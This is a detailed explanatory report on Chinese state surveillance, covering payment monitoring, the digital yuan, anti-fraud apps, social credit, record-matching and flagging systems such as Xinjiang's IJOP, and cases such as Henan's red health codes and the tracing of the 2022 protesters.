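*r*ᵢ = (1 − *α*)*s*ᵢ + *α*(*w*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*r*ₙ)

where *s*ᵢ is the account's own score, *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its transfers that go to account *j*, and *α* sets how much the neighbours count. Take a donor whose own score is 0 and who made one of ten transfers to the fund. If the fund scores 1, the other recipients score 0 and *α* is 0.5, the donor scores 0.05. With an alert threshold of 0.04, all 300 such donors would raise alerts. That might help to find a fraud ring's accomplices, but here it produces a list of people who support detained workers.

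China's rules leave each institution to design its own monitoring standards, so it is unclear how widely banks there use these methods. Hong Kong, which has its own anti-money-laundering laws, provides a real case of the third kind. In December 2019 its police arrested four people connected to Spark Alliance, a fund that paid for protesters' legal help, and froze HK$70 million on suspicion of money laundering. Police said some of the money had been used to buy personal insurance products, while supporters called the arrests an attempt to cut off legal aid. HSBC had already closed the account the fund used because its use didn't match the stated purpose.

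### Who checks the payment companies

In July 2025 the central bank proposed that its headquarters directly supervise 27 large institutions for compliance with these rules, up from 23. Caixin's *China to Put Alipay, Tenpay Under Tighter Anti-Money Laundering Scrutiny* (2025) reported that the additions included Alipay, Tenpay and NetsUnion. This was still a draft, although Liao (2025) treated the change as already made in *China Adds Alipay, Tenpay to PBOC's Anti-Money Laundering Watchlist Amid Tightened Oversight*. The final notice took effect that December. Lexology reports that it puts certain national institutions under headquarters' supervision but does not list them. The plan for Alipay and Tenpay therefore probably went ahead.

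Direct supervision changes who inspects the companies' controls, but it doesn't by itself give the central bank a live feed of everyone's purchases. Alipay and Tenpay were obvious candidates for it because they hold most of the market, even though the IMF counted 186 licensed payment firms at the end of 2023.

Much of this system follows international standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, expects its members to make banks identify customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. It last fully evaluated China in 2019. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2019) reproduces that evaluation and describes how financial intelligence work is divided among the monitoring centre, a central bank bureau and 36 provincial branches. The evaluators saw high potential in this arrangement but criticised incomplete access to data and fragmented analysis. ChinaFile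 made similar criticisms of police systems.

By 2022 China complied fully with 9 of FATF's 40 recommendations, largely with 22, partially with 5 and not at all with 4, according to FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022). The next evaluation is under way or about to start. FATF listed June 2026 as a possible date for the visit to China and February 2027 for discussing the results.

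The IMF criticised China for not requiring banks to pay extra attention to the accounts of its own senior officials. Customer rules in force since January 2026 require such checks for foreign politicians and their families. Party disciplinary investigators can examine Chinese officials' accounts, but only if the party decides to investigate them.

### The digital yuan

The e-CNY began as digital cash. Users can make larger payments from their wallets if they provide more identification.

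| Wallet | Identification | Maximum balance | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 | Phone number | 10,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan |
| Tier 3 | Phone number and identity document | 20,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| Tier 2 | The above and a bank account | 500,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| Tier 1 | The above, checked in person at a bank | None | None |

The central bank calls its approach "controllable anonymity". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains the term using remarks by Mu Changchun, who led the central bank's digital currency institute. The shop doesn't learn who paid. The central bank sees a wallet linked to a phone number but, Mu said, its rules don't allow it to ask the phone company whose number it is. If software detects signs of fraud, the central bank can refer the wallet to the police, who can ask the phone company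 to identify the user.

On 1 January 2026 the e-CNY changed from digital cash into something closer to a bank deposit. Money in a commercial bank's e-CNY wallet is now a debt that the bank owes the customer, with interest and deposit insurance, according to Xinhua's *China to enhance digital yuan management with deposit features starting 2026* (2025). China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026) notes that only real-name wallets earn interest. This gives people a small reason to identify themselves. A new central platform manages wallets, issuance and payments between institutions, and provides "intelligent risk controls".

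Digital yuan transactions had reached a total of 4.3 billion, worth about 31 trillion yuan, by the end of September 2026, up from 3.48 billion worth 16.7 trillion ten months earlier. Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) reports 99.67 million transactions worth 1.87 trillion yuan for September. The average was nearly 18,800 yuan per transaction, so large transfers by businesses and public bodies must account for most of the value.

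The e-CNY is still a minor source for everyday surveillance. People had opened 230 million personal wallets by November 2025, according to Xin's *China to launch next-generation digital yuan framework in 2026*. September's transactions therefore come to fewer than one for every two wallets. Chinese banks handled 168.5 billion non-cash payments in the third quarter of 2025, or about 56 billion a month, according to the People's Bank of China's *2025年第三季度支付体系运行总体情况* (2025). That monthly figure is more than 500 times the number of e-CNY transactions in September, a year later. Police who want to know what someone buys will learn far more from Alipay, WeChat Pay and the banks.

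The e-CNY's smart contracts, programs that release money when certain conditions are met, could change this. Existing uses include subsidies, shopping coupons and migrant workers' wages. The same technology could stop a particular person from buying a train ticket, but there is no documented case of this.

### Anti-fraud apps and frozen accounts

China's national risk assessment, which the IMF reviewed, ranked phone and online fraud as the country's biggest money-laundering threat. In 2021 the police ministry launched the National Anti-Fraud Center app, which warns of suspicious calls and messages, checks phones for malicious apps and lets people report scams. To do this, it requests broad access to the phone. Many local officials, schools and employers pressed people to install it.

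The Financial Times reported in September 2021 that police had used the app to identify and question people who had visited foreign financial news sites. A man in Shanghai said police called him after he visited one and asked whether he had contacts abroad. Foreign investment sites can be fraudulent, so the call may have begun as a real warning, but the question about contacts went well beyond fraud. China Digital Times, a US-based site that archives and translates censored Chinese posts, reports that rights groups have also said officials force Tibetans to install an anti-fraud app that researchers found could be used for surveillance.

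The site also translated a food blogger's post, deleted by Weibo's censors, about what happens when a report is wrong. Her bank balance showed zero, and her other banks then froze her accounts too. A policeman in Shaoxing asked her on the phone, "Why have you been committing fraud?" She had to travel to a police station there to find out that a student's mother had paid the blogger tuition fees and later reported a scam. Police went through the mother's bank statements and asked her about each account, and she did not recognise the blogger's. The blogger's accounts were still frozen three days after the first was frozen.

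The police had a fast way to freeze accounts and apparently didn't check first whether the payment had an innocent explanation, which is enough to explain this mistake without an algorithm. The blogger pointed out that anyone could get their enemies' accounts frozen by sending each of them a penny and reporting a scam. The story comes from one person's post, and there are no public figures on how many freezes are mistaken. According to official figures, the campaign solved nearly 400,000 fraud cases, and 41,000 suspects were transferred from Myanmar.

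### Social credit is not a national score

China has no national score that rises with a citizen's good behaviour and falls with bad, though many people outside the country believe the government gives one to every citizen.

The belief grew partly out of Sesame Credit, which Ant launched in 2015. It gave willing Alipay users a score from 350 to 950, and those with high scores could rent a bicycle without a deposit. In January 2017, Citizen Lab described Alipay as part of a pilot for a nationwide system of individual scores. That was a reasonable reading at the time, because the central bank had let eight companies, including one of Ant's, prepare to offer personal credit scoring. Later in 2017 the bank declined to license any of them, and Sesame Credit continued as a commercial programme.

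Some cities tried their own scoring schemes. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started residents at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. Most schemes offered minor benefits such as library privileges, and few residents took much notice of the schemes. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to give rewards but not to restrict people's access to public services or their legal rights.

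In *Social Credit* (2023), the China researcher Vincent Brussee describes the social credit system as a collection of poorly connected databases and blacklists, much of it low-tech and aimed mainly at businesses. The part with the harshest effects on individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to repay a debt. People on the list cannot fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The list held about 8.5 million people in late 2023, or 0.6 percent of the population. Enforcing the travel bans does not require AI, because a ticket system only has to look up an identity number.

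A company's social credit file combines its licences, tax ratings, inspections and penalties, linked by a unique 18-character code. A restaurant with repeated hygiene violations may face more inspections or lose the chance to bid for public contracts. In *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2023), the legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found that politically connected firms in Zhejiang province scored higher. The difference came from a "social responsibility" category that rewarded government honours and contributions to causes the party approves of, so politics entered the ratings mainly as a reward for firms close to the party.

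### How much political use is documented

The best evidence comes from individual prosecutions that involved payments. Mayila Yakufu, a Uyghur woman from Xinjiang, was sentenced to six and a half years for financing terrorism. Her relatives say she had sent savings to her parents in Australia to help them buy a house. In 2025 a court in Linfen, in Shanxi province, convicted two preachers from an unregistered Protestant church of fraud for collecting offerings from members, according to Christian rights groups. In both cases the authorities treated ordinary transfers as crimes, but it is unclear whether financial monitoring first drew their attention or police looked for the payments after choosing a target.

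The court blacklist has also affected critics. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found he couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case over something he had posted. The list worked as designed, and any political element was in the original lawsuit.

There is much less evidence that police find unknown dissidents by searching payment data. Xinjiang's IJOP includes bank records, and police in Harbin's Xiangfang district wanted software to reconstruct the financial relationships of key persons, but neither fact shows that such a search has identified anyone the police were not already watching. In the best-known case of officials using digital controls against bank customers, in Henan in 2022, they used health codes rather than payment records. Freezing a protester's account does not require AI, and democracies have done it too.

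The lack of cases is hard to interpret because banks must keep suspicious-transaction reports confidential. A donor whom police questioned because of a report would probably never learn that it existed.

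## How separate records are combined and people are flagged

A hotel registration, a camera sighting and a bank transfer are of limited use to police until software can establish that they concern the same person. Engineers call this data fusion. Software can then search the joined records and flag people who fit a pattern, including people nobody had suspected. Joining records works fairly well where an identity number is available, but there is much less evidence that the software flags the right people.

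### Matching records to a person

An identity number from a hotel or train ticket matches one entry in the population register exactly. Other clues are less certain. For example, the face of a passer-by on a street camera may resemble a particular man's photograph, and a scanner beside the camera may have picked up that man's phone.

Software can combine uncertain clues like these with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that two records belong together by the strength of each clue:

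odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Here *L* is how many times more likely the clue is if this is the right man than if it is someone else. In a city of a million people, the odds that a random passer-by is the man are about 1 to a million. If the face match is 10,000 times more likely for him than for a stranger, the odds become 1 to 100. If his phone is also in range, which would be true for only one stranger in 1,000, the odds become 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent. But the formula assumes that the clues are independent, and it would also give 91 percent for a brother who looks like him and has borrowed his phone.

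*A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) describes a police database from Zhengzhou, in central China, that linked phones to faces. Police had put cameras and phone scanners at the gates of an apartment complex. In four days, the scanners picked up more than 67,000 phones and the cameras captured about 8,700 different faces. The software matched about 3,000 phones with faces, with varying confidence. This was under 5 percent of the phones detected, but many of the phones detected probably belonged to people who never came near the cameras.

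### One person, one file

Older police software collected records but left people to organise them. It could link someone's details to their current location only at security checkpoints, such as those in airports. Its replacement, sold as "one person, one file", sorts the records into a file for each individual and keeps the file up to date. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Reuters had found more than 50 public documents showing that dozens of Chinese entities had bought such software over four years. Most buyers were police, but party bodies responsible for political and legal affairs opened 10 of the bids, according to Tech Observer.

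Such a system can start a file without a name. It groups face images with similar embeddings, and attaches an identity when one of the images closely matches an identity photograph. If the similarity threshold is too strict, one person ends up with several files, and if it is too loose, two people share one. According to one tender, the system "can optimize the accuracy of file creation as the amount of data increases". This is plausible, since more pictures of someone show more angles, but more data can also reinforce a mistake. For example, once two cousins share a file, new pictures of either will match it.

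Reuters found winning bids ranging from a few million yuan to nearly 200 million, according to Taipei Times (2022), and experts warned that cost and bureaucracy could still leave the national network disjointed. Police are still buying these systems, now often called "holographic" or "holistic" archives. In 2025, police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a contract worth only about $200,000 for one, according to Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*.

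### From shared trips to a score

Once each person has a file, software can look for links between files, such as calls, shared hotel rooms and journeys on the same train. A sensible system gives less weight to events that involve many people. One method, which the physicist Mark Newman devised for studying scientists who write papers together, gives each shared event a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of people involved. Two people sharing a hotel room get a weight of 1, while two passengers on a train carrying 1,001 people get 0.001. Strangers who commute on that train every working day would still accumulate the same weight as the hotel guests after about four years. It is unclear what weights, if any, Chinese police systems use.

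Police can then apply a rule, for example that anyone who shares a room with a key person needs checking. A learned score instead weighs many features at once:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)))

Each *x* is 1 if the person has a feature and 0 if not. Training determines *b* and the weights *w*. If *b* is −6, someone with none of the features scores 0.25 percent, and someone with two features weighted 2 and 1.5 scores 7.6 percent.

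The weights depend on the examples used in training. Attacks are too rare to provide many examples of real attackers, so engineers are likely to use past arrests instead. The model then learns whom police tend to arrest. If police mostly arrested petitioners, petitioners get high scores, police check them more often, and the next round of training data contains even more of them.

The New York Times' *An Invisible Cage* describes two successes that Chinese police or state media reported. In one, an alert about a couple who were rarely in the same place led police to conclude that their marriage was fake. In the other, software flagged a man who repeatedly entered a residential compound with different companions, and police discovered a pyramid scheme. Neither report gives the number of genuine couples or residents with innocent guests who set off the same alerts. The newspaper called the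 new predictive technologies "largely unproven".

### Police clouds and key-person lists

Much of this combining is supposed to happen in provincial systems called police clouds. The Ministry of Public Security issued a regulation in 2015 to improve national information sharing through them, according to Nextgov's *What Do China’s Police Collect on Citizens in Order to Predict Crime?* (2017). Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes them as designed to track and predict the activities of activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities, among other functions. The organisation based this description largely on tenders and official announcements.

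A cloud makes it easier to track people on key-person lists. The ministry's standard list has seven groups: suspected terrorists, people considered a threat to stability, people with serious criminal records, drug users, fugitives, persistent petitioners, and people with mental illnesses whom police consider dangerous. When a listed person's identity number appears in a hotel or ticket record, the software can alert the police station responsible for that person. Matching identity numbers requires no prediction and hardly any AI, and it is probably the most dependable function of these systems.

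Some lists hold far more than names. An early product from the company Hongda let police record details about people who practised Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, including who had introduced them to it, where and with whom they practised, and how devoted they were. *China's Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets*, an article reposted by the Central Tibetan Administration, counts at least 13 police tenders for key-person databases in seven provinces or major cities between October 2015 and May 2019. It also identifies 40 companies that build surveillance databases.

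Officials can add new groups whenever they like. A 2021 tender from Henan, a province of 99 million people, divided journalists into red, yellow and green, with red the most dangerous. According to Euronews (2021), the system would warn police when a journalist checked into a hotel, bought a ticket or crossed the provincial border, and at least 2,000 officials and police officers would operate it. Biometric Update's *Chinese province to use facial recognition to track foreign journalists and others* notes that the software company Neusoft won the 5-million-yuan contract, but that Reuters could not confirm that the system was running.

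### Inside the Xinjiang app

The best-documented system for combining records is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Most of what is known about how it works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). In early 2018, the organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The app was publicly available at the time. Human Rights Watch enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Cure53 read the code and rebuilt dozens of screens, which someone familiar with the app recognised.

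The researchers could see what officers had to record and what kinds of alert officers could receive. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not see how the central system, which Human Rights Watch calls "largely a black box", chose whom to flag, how often it did so, or how many alerts turned out to be justified.

Procurement notices and the app's code show that the data included records from cameras, WiFi sniffers, checkpoints, visitor registers in housing estates and schools, and parcel deliveries, including X-ray images of the parcels. From July 2016, drivers also had to scan their identity cards at petrol stations. Radio Free Asia's *China Sets Up 'Big Data' System For Preventive Policing in Xinjiang* also lists health records as a source.

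Officials supplied the rest, often during home visits. The forms had fields for a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, bank account and relatives. Officials also had a list of 36 types of people who needed special attention. These included released prisoners, people who had returned from abroad, and people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, or had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The last type on the list was "other". Officials also had to note whether someone used any of 51 suspicious network tools. Most were VPNs or foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, but the list also included iMessage, which comes with every iPhone.

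The central system sent officers "investigative missions", each describing a person, vehicle or event. The officer investigated, chose an explanation from a menu and reported whether police needed to look further.

| Trigger | Probable source | Some explanations on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Meter readings | New appliances, renovation, farming |
| Vehicle "off-grid" | Road checkpoints | Under repair, unused, lent to someone |
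| Identity card "off-grid" | Checkpoints and card readers | In hospital, at school, on a tour |
| Driver is not the car's registered owner | Petrol stations | Borrowed, rented or recently sold car |
| Phone registered to someone else | Unclear, perhaps scanners at checkpoints | Lent to someone |
| Abroad "too long" | Border records | Study, business, tourism |

The app's designers clearly expected many harmless explanations. The menu for electricity also listed cutting or welding tools with no reasonable domestic use, so the designers were presumably worried about home-made weapons.

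The menus also show gaps in the data. The explanations for a missing identity card included criminal detention and "political education", the official name for the mass internment programme. Officers would hardly have needed these options if the platform had reliably received the state's own detention records. Human Rights Watch draws a similar conclusion from the option "left Xinjiang", because an IJOP connected to police systems in other provinces would have had a record of where the person went.

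The platform could identify someone at checkpoints by card, face or phone. Some gates secretly collected codes from phones as people walked through. Officers were instructed to gather information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Officials soon also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, they used it to choose "politically reliable" people for a programme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. The same state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, also built an IJOP under a 281 million yuan contract in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with a large Hui Muslim population. It is unclear how police use the system there.

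### Rules or machine learning

The company announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to build a big data program to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP looked far simpler, and that much of it appeared to consist of "simple conditional statements", such as one that orders an investigation if a car's driver is not its registered owner.

The app did use some machine learning, in software from the Chinese company Face++ that checked whether a face matched an identity photograph. Recognising faces and plates on camera also needs neural networks. A trained model could have flagged "unusual" electricity use, but so could a fixed limit on the meter reading. Researchers from the company and the Xinjiang police had written about using people's power consumption to predict how much of a political threat they posed, but this doesn't show that the platform did so. Most likely,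 in 2017 machine-learning software recognised people and vehicles while fixed rules chose most of the people to investigate. The central system may have changed a great deal since then.

The distinction matters less to the person flagged than one might expect, because a rule that works as intended on correct data can still send police to someone who has borrowed a cousin's car.

### How triggers add up

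Chinese authorities have said that their systems target criminals in Xinjiang "with precision". This is hard to believe of any system with so many triggers, because the false alarms add up. Suppose ten independent triggers each flag 1 percent of innocent people. An innocent person's chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, so 9.6 percent would set off at least one. Among the roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, that is about 1.2 million people. Even if 1,000 people were planning violence and the system caught all of them, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of those flagged.

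| Rule for flagging, at 1 percent per trigger | Innocent people flagged | Out of 13 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 10 independent triggers | 9.6% | 1.2 million |
| Any of 36 independent triggers | 30% | 3.9 million |
| At least two of 10 independent triggers | 0.4% | 55,000 |
| Any of 10 triggers that all catch the same people | 1% | 130,000 |

Real triggers fall between independence and complete overlap. A trader who travels to Kazakhstan is more likely than a farmer to use WhatsApp, change phone numbers and go off-grid. Overlap reduces the number of people flagged, but the trader collects several flags for a single harmless fact about his life. Requiring two triggers would therefore protect him much less than the table suggests.

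Triggers based on relationships can flag many more people. The app counted people as "problematic" if they were related to someone who had started a new phone account. If 5 percent of people start a new account in a year and each person has ten relatives, about 40 percent of the population would be flagged. No real trigger rates are public, so these figures show only how quickly modest rates can add up.

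### The Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet shows which flags preceded detention in one part of Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes the spreadsheet, which lists more than 2,000 people detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. For each person, it gives a reason for the detention, usually in a sentence or two, and the batch in which the IJOP flagged them.

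Radio Free Asia received the list from an anonymous source, so Human Rights Watch checked whether it was authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Two of its nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on the Supreme People's Court's public blacklist. Researchers found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on WeChat, mostly with profiles that fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. They also called one of the two foreign numbers, and the woman who answered confirmed that she was the sister of someone on the list. A forger could have faked some of this evidence, but is very unlikely to have faked all of it.

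The sister's case also shows that a few phone calls could get a person flagged. The IJOP had flagged the woman in Aksu, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, which the file listed with their length in seconds.

Most of the other flags also concerned people's relationships, their communications, or the fact that they had travelled or stayed with someone under suspicion. Reasons for detention included studying the Quran in the 1980s, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after 1980. About 10 percent of the entries cited terrorism or extremism, but none of these alleged a violent act or a plan for one. Roughly a fifth of that group, about 40 of more than 2,000 people overall, were accused of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. The rest were relatives of someone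 accused of this or of someone detained for terrorism.

The list contains only people whom officials detained, so it can't show how often the IJOP's flags led to detention. It would look the same whether the platform had flagged 3,000 people in the area or 30,000. Officials also assessed people after the platform flagged them, so some of the written reasons may be justifications they added later. The list is still strong evidence that these flags could lead to detention.

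### The foreigner dashboard in Zhangjiakou

In January 2026 Marc Hofer of NetAskari, a former China correspondent, came across an unsecured website called the "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel", built for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The login page had the username and password already filled in, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

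The platform held almost 12,000 entries and purportedly tracked more than 700 foreigners living in the city. Some files included hotel stays, hospital visits, petrol purchases, and the person's carriage and seat on a train. The platform also held photographs from a ski resort's facial recognition gates, which is unusually clear evidence that data from a private business had reached a system built for police. One menu grouped people from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the "Five Eyes Alliance", after the intelligence-sharing pact between those countries.

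The personal data is almost certainly real. Hofer found his own photograph, passport number and old mobile number among the records of about 350 foreign journalists based in Beijing around 2021. The portraits looked like the ones officials take for visa renewals. The database listed 78 sightings of Sophia Yan, a former correspondent for London's Telegraph, at one intersection, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance*. The New York Times linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells surveillance equipment to police and patented an almost identical design in 2023. The platform listed recent logins under several police stations.

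Much less is known about whether the platform worked. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* says it was a test system without a live data feed. Some pages contained dummy text, and everyone had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, presumably a placeholder. Zheng's report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which brought the find to a wider audience in May, mentions that it was a demonstration version but also says that algorithms have made it impossible for reporters to slip away from the police. The dashboard doesn't support that claim, but it does show that someone had joined real records from many sources, and what police wanted to do with them. The site had disappeared by May.

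Checking the data was essential because a convincing dashboard is easy to fake. Hofer had earlier found a similar dashboard with fake data on a server in the United States. It labelled key persons and graphed their contacts. Bitter Winter, an online magazine about religious freedom in China, suggests that a student may have built it.

### Wrong matches and old data

A wrong match between databases can harm a person more than a match missed because the databases don't connect. The reason officials gave for detaining one person on the Aksu list was that someone else had used the person's lost identity card. The records were matched as designed, since the card number did belong to the person detained.

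People can also create suspicious records while trying to avoid them. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had used her phone number. Her mother answered 11 years, but the official said it was 7 and accused her of lying. Frightened, her mother bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

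Even a correct record goes out of date. If 10 percent of phone numbers change hands each year, about 41 percent of the numbers in a five-year-old list no longer belong to the person named. The Zhangjiakou platform still held journalists' details from around 2021, although some of the journalists, including Hofer, had left China. Officials can also enter false information. An official in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that colleagues who had to trace a missing villager would themselves suggest that he had just been working in the fields, then record that as the explanation.

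### Leaks and illicit sales

Joining records makes a leak worse, because a single breach can expose all of them. In June 2022 an anonymous seller offered more than 23 terabytes of data, supposedly from the Shanghai police and covering a billion people, for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000. The seller released a sample of 750,000 records. Reporters phoned people in the sample, and several confirmed details, including reports they had made to the police. Nobody has verified the figure of a billion. Security researchers concluded that a management page for the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.

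Insiders sell records too. In 2016 reporters at the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily paid 700 yuan, about $100, for a colleague's personal records, which included his hotel stays, flights and border crossings. In 2024 researchers at the American security company SpyCloud described brokers on Telegram who still sold such records and openly recruited people with access to police, bank and phone company databases. Better passwords would do little to stop these sales, because the insiders already have permission to log in.

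## What officials do after the system raises an alert

An alert has no effect until someone acts on it. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper described how Hangzhou's City Brain matched a man on the street with a known fugitive. Police arrested him within 17 minutes, according to Ryan and colleagues. That case was easy because police know to arrest a fugitive. But if the system detects that a petitioner has bought a train ticket, an official has to decide whether it matters, whom to send, and what they should do on arrival.

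### From the command centre to the front door

Zhejiang province's "Safe Zhejiang" system, introduced in 2017, shows how an alert is supposed to lead to action. Residents sent in information through an app. A command centre displayed video feeds beside charts of public mood, with problem areas flashing red, and sent orders to local officials, grid workers and volunteers, according to Thornton (2023), a political scientist at Oxford.

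A grid worker is a local employee or volunteer who watches and serves a small block of homes, typically about 300 households or 1,000 people. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei, a political scientist, told Cheung (2024) that the worker patrols the block and uses a phone app to report problems with safety, traffic, sanitation and social stability. Beijing's Dongcheng district tried the model in 2004, and by the end of 2016, 93 percent of communities said they had adopted it. Pei still called the model "a work in progress", because the workers must be paid and their reports are hard to combine. Grid workers cannot legally force their way into a home, though Thornton describes much of what they did during the pandemic as "quasi-legal".

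Police often start with a phone call, which takes little effort. They can also visit people at home, make them sign a pledge, stop them from making a trip or detain them. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that users of Chinese social media complain of police visits after buying something like a drone. Such posts rarely establish what prompted the visit.

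Officials sometimes put pressure on a target through family or employers. In 2022 a man who had shared information about protests said police had called both him and his father. A lawyer who was helping protesters avoided calls from her firm because she knew it wanted to pass on a message from judicial officials. Both spoke to Yang for *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (2022). Qi Hong had already left China when he projected slogans against the Communist Party onto a building in Chengdu in August 2025, so police questioned his mother.

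### Pei's argument

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends more on informants and party organisation than on technology. His evidence comes from yearbooks that local governments publish about their own work, from which he estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, about 1 percent of the population, serve as general informants, mostly unpaid. Another 7.3 to 12.7 million are on watch lists, according to China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024).

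These are rough estimates, scaled up from the localities that disclosed figures, and they count someone who reports once a year the same as someone who reports every day. Only about 3 percent of what general informants report concerns "enemy intelligence", such as what a particular dissident is doing. The rest covers what is going on in society. Police also recruit their own informants. In Shaanxi province, about 10 percent of these police informants infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, and 40 percent watched places such as stations and libraries.

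Party organisation matters most around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, when local officials may assign five people to watch a single target. If 10 million people are on the lists, watching one in a hundred of them this way would take 500,000 people, a quarter the number of China's 2 million uniformed police.

Newer systems weaken part of this argument. Police in Kunshan, near Shanghai, say their software blocked a fraudulent transfer of 500,000 yuan within ten minutes and traced 87 linked accounts. They arrested nine suspects within three days. The AI Justice Atlas, an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, reports the police's estimate that this would normally have taken five or six officers two weeks. The police chose the example, but the saving is plausible because tracing accounts is desk work. Weber argues that language models are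 also taking over the job of directing police units from command centres, and expects robots to start arresting dissidents.

No robot is known to have done so yet. For now, AI mostly saves labour in finding people and analysing records. Software that reports when a petitioner's phone leaves the county could replace much of a five-person team, but someone still has to stop the petitioner. Informants can also hear conversations that leave no digital record. Pei's argument is therefore stronger on what happens after an alert than on how police find people. A mask alone didn't protect protesters in 2022, although Pei told Cheung that the technology is easy to defeat with a mask or by wrapping a phone in foil.

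### Red health codes in Henan

During the pandemic, phone apps gave each user a green, yellow or red health code. People needed a green code to use public transport or enter most public places, and grid workers did much of the checking. Local governments could change the rules for assigning codes and add their own data.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May, and more planned to come in June. Then depositors' health codes began to turn red, and some who arrived by train scanned a code at the station exit and couldn't leave.

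Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that a depositor in Qingdao said her Zhengzhou health code turned red on 11 June, before she had travelled, and her Qingdao code turned red a week later. Another depositor said the codes of four relatives in her registered household had also turned red, so whoever made the change had probably used the household register.

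City investigators found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 after arriving in Henan and 871 while outside the province. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two officials in the city's epidemic control centre, decided to assign the codes and had two other officials and a manager at the city's data company do it. Feng was also a deputy head of the party commission that oversees the city's police. There is no sign that an algorithm selected the depositors. In their announcement, the investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details.

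Feng lost his posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. The penalties were disciplinary, not criminal, and came only after national media covered the story. Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes. Many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). In July several thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them. By August 2024 Zhang was party secretary of the city's culture and tourism bureau, according to Caixin Global's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024).

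### How police traced the White Paper protesters

In late November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns, often holding up blank sheets of paper. Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised Beijing partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai also had to wait for instructions, Pei said, and more cameras would not have solved either problem.

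Police were much quicker to find people afterwards. Hundreds gathered by Beijing's Liangma River on Sunday 27 November. By Monday evening police had phoned one woman who was there and five of her friends, according to AFP's *Beijing protesters spooked by phone calls from police*. When one friend refused to answer, an officer went to the friend's home.

The best-documented method is tracing people through their phone location, which real-name registration makes easy. Gan and Xiong, in *Chinese police are using cellphone data to track down protesters*, describe a recorded call in which a protester denied having been at the river and the caller replied, "Then why did your cellphone number show up there?" The Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes another protester, Zhang, who wore a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket in some bushes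 to lose men who seemed to be following him. Police called him the next day and said they had detected his phone in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers knocked on his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived.

It is less clear how police got the locations. Lokman Tsui of Citizen Lab told Yang that police could simply ask phone companies which numbers had connected to which mast. Deccan Herald instead mentions street devices that imitate a mast and record the phones of passers-by.

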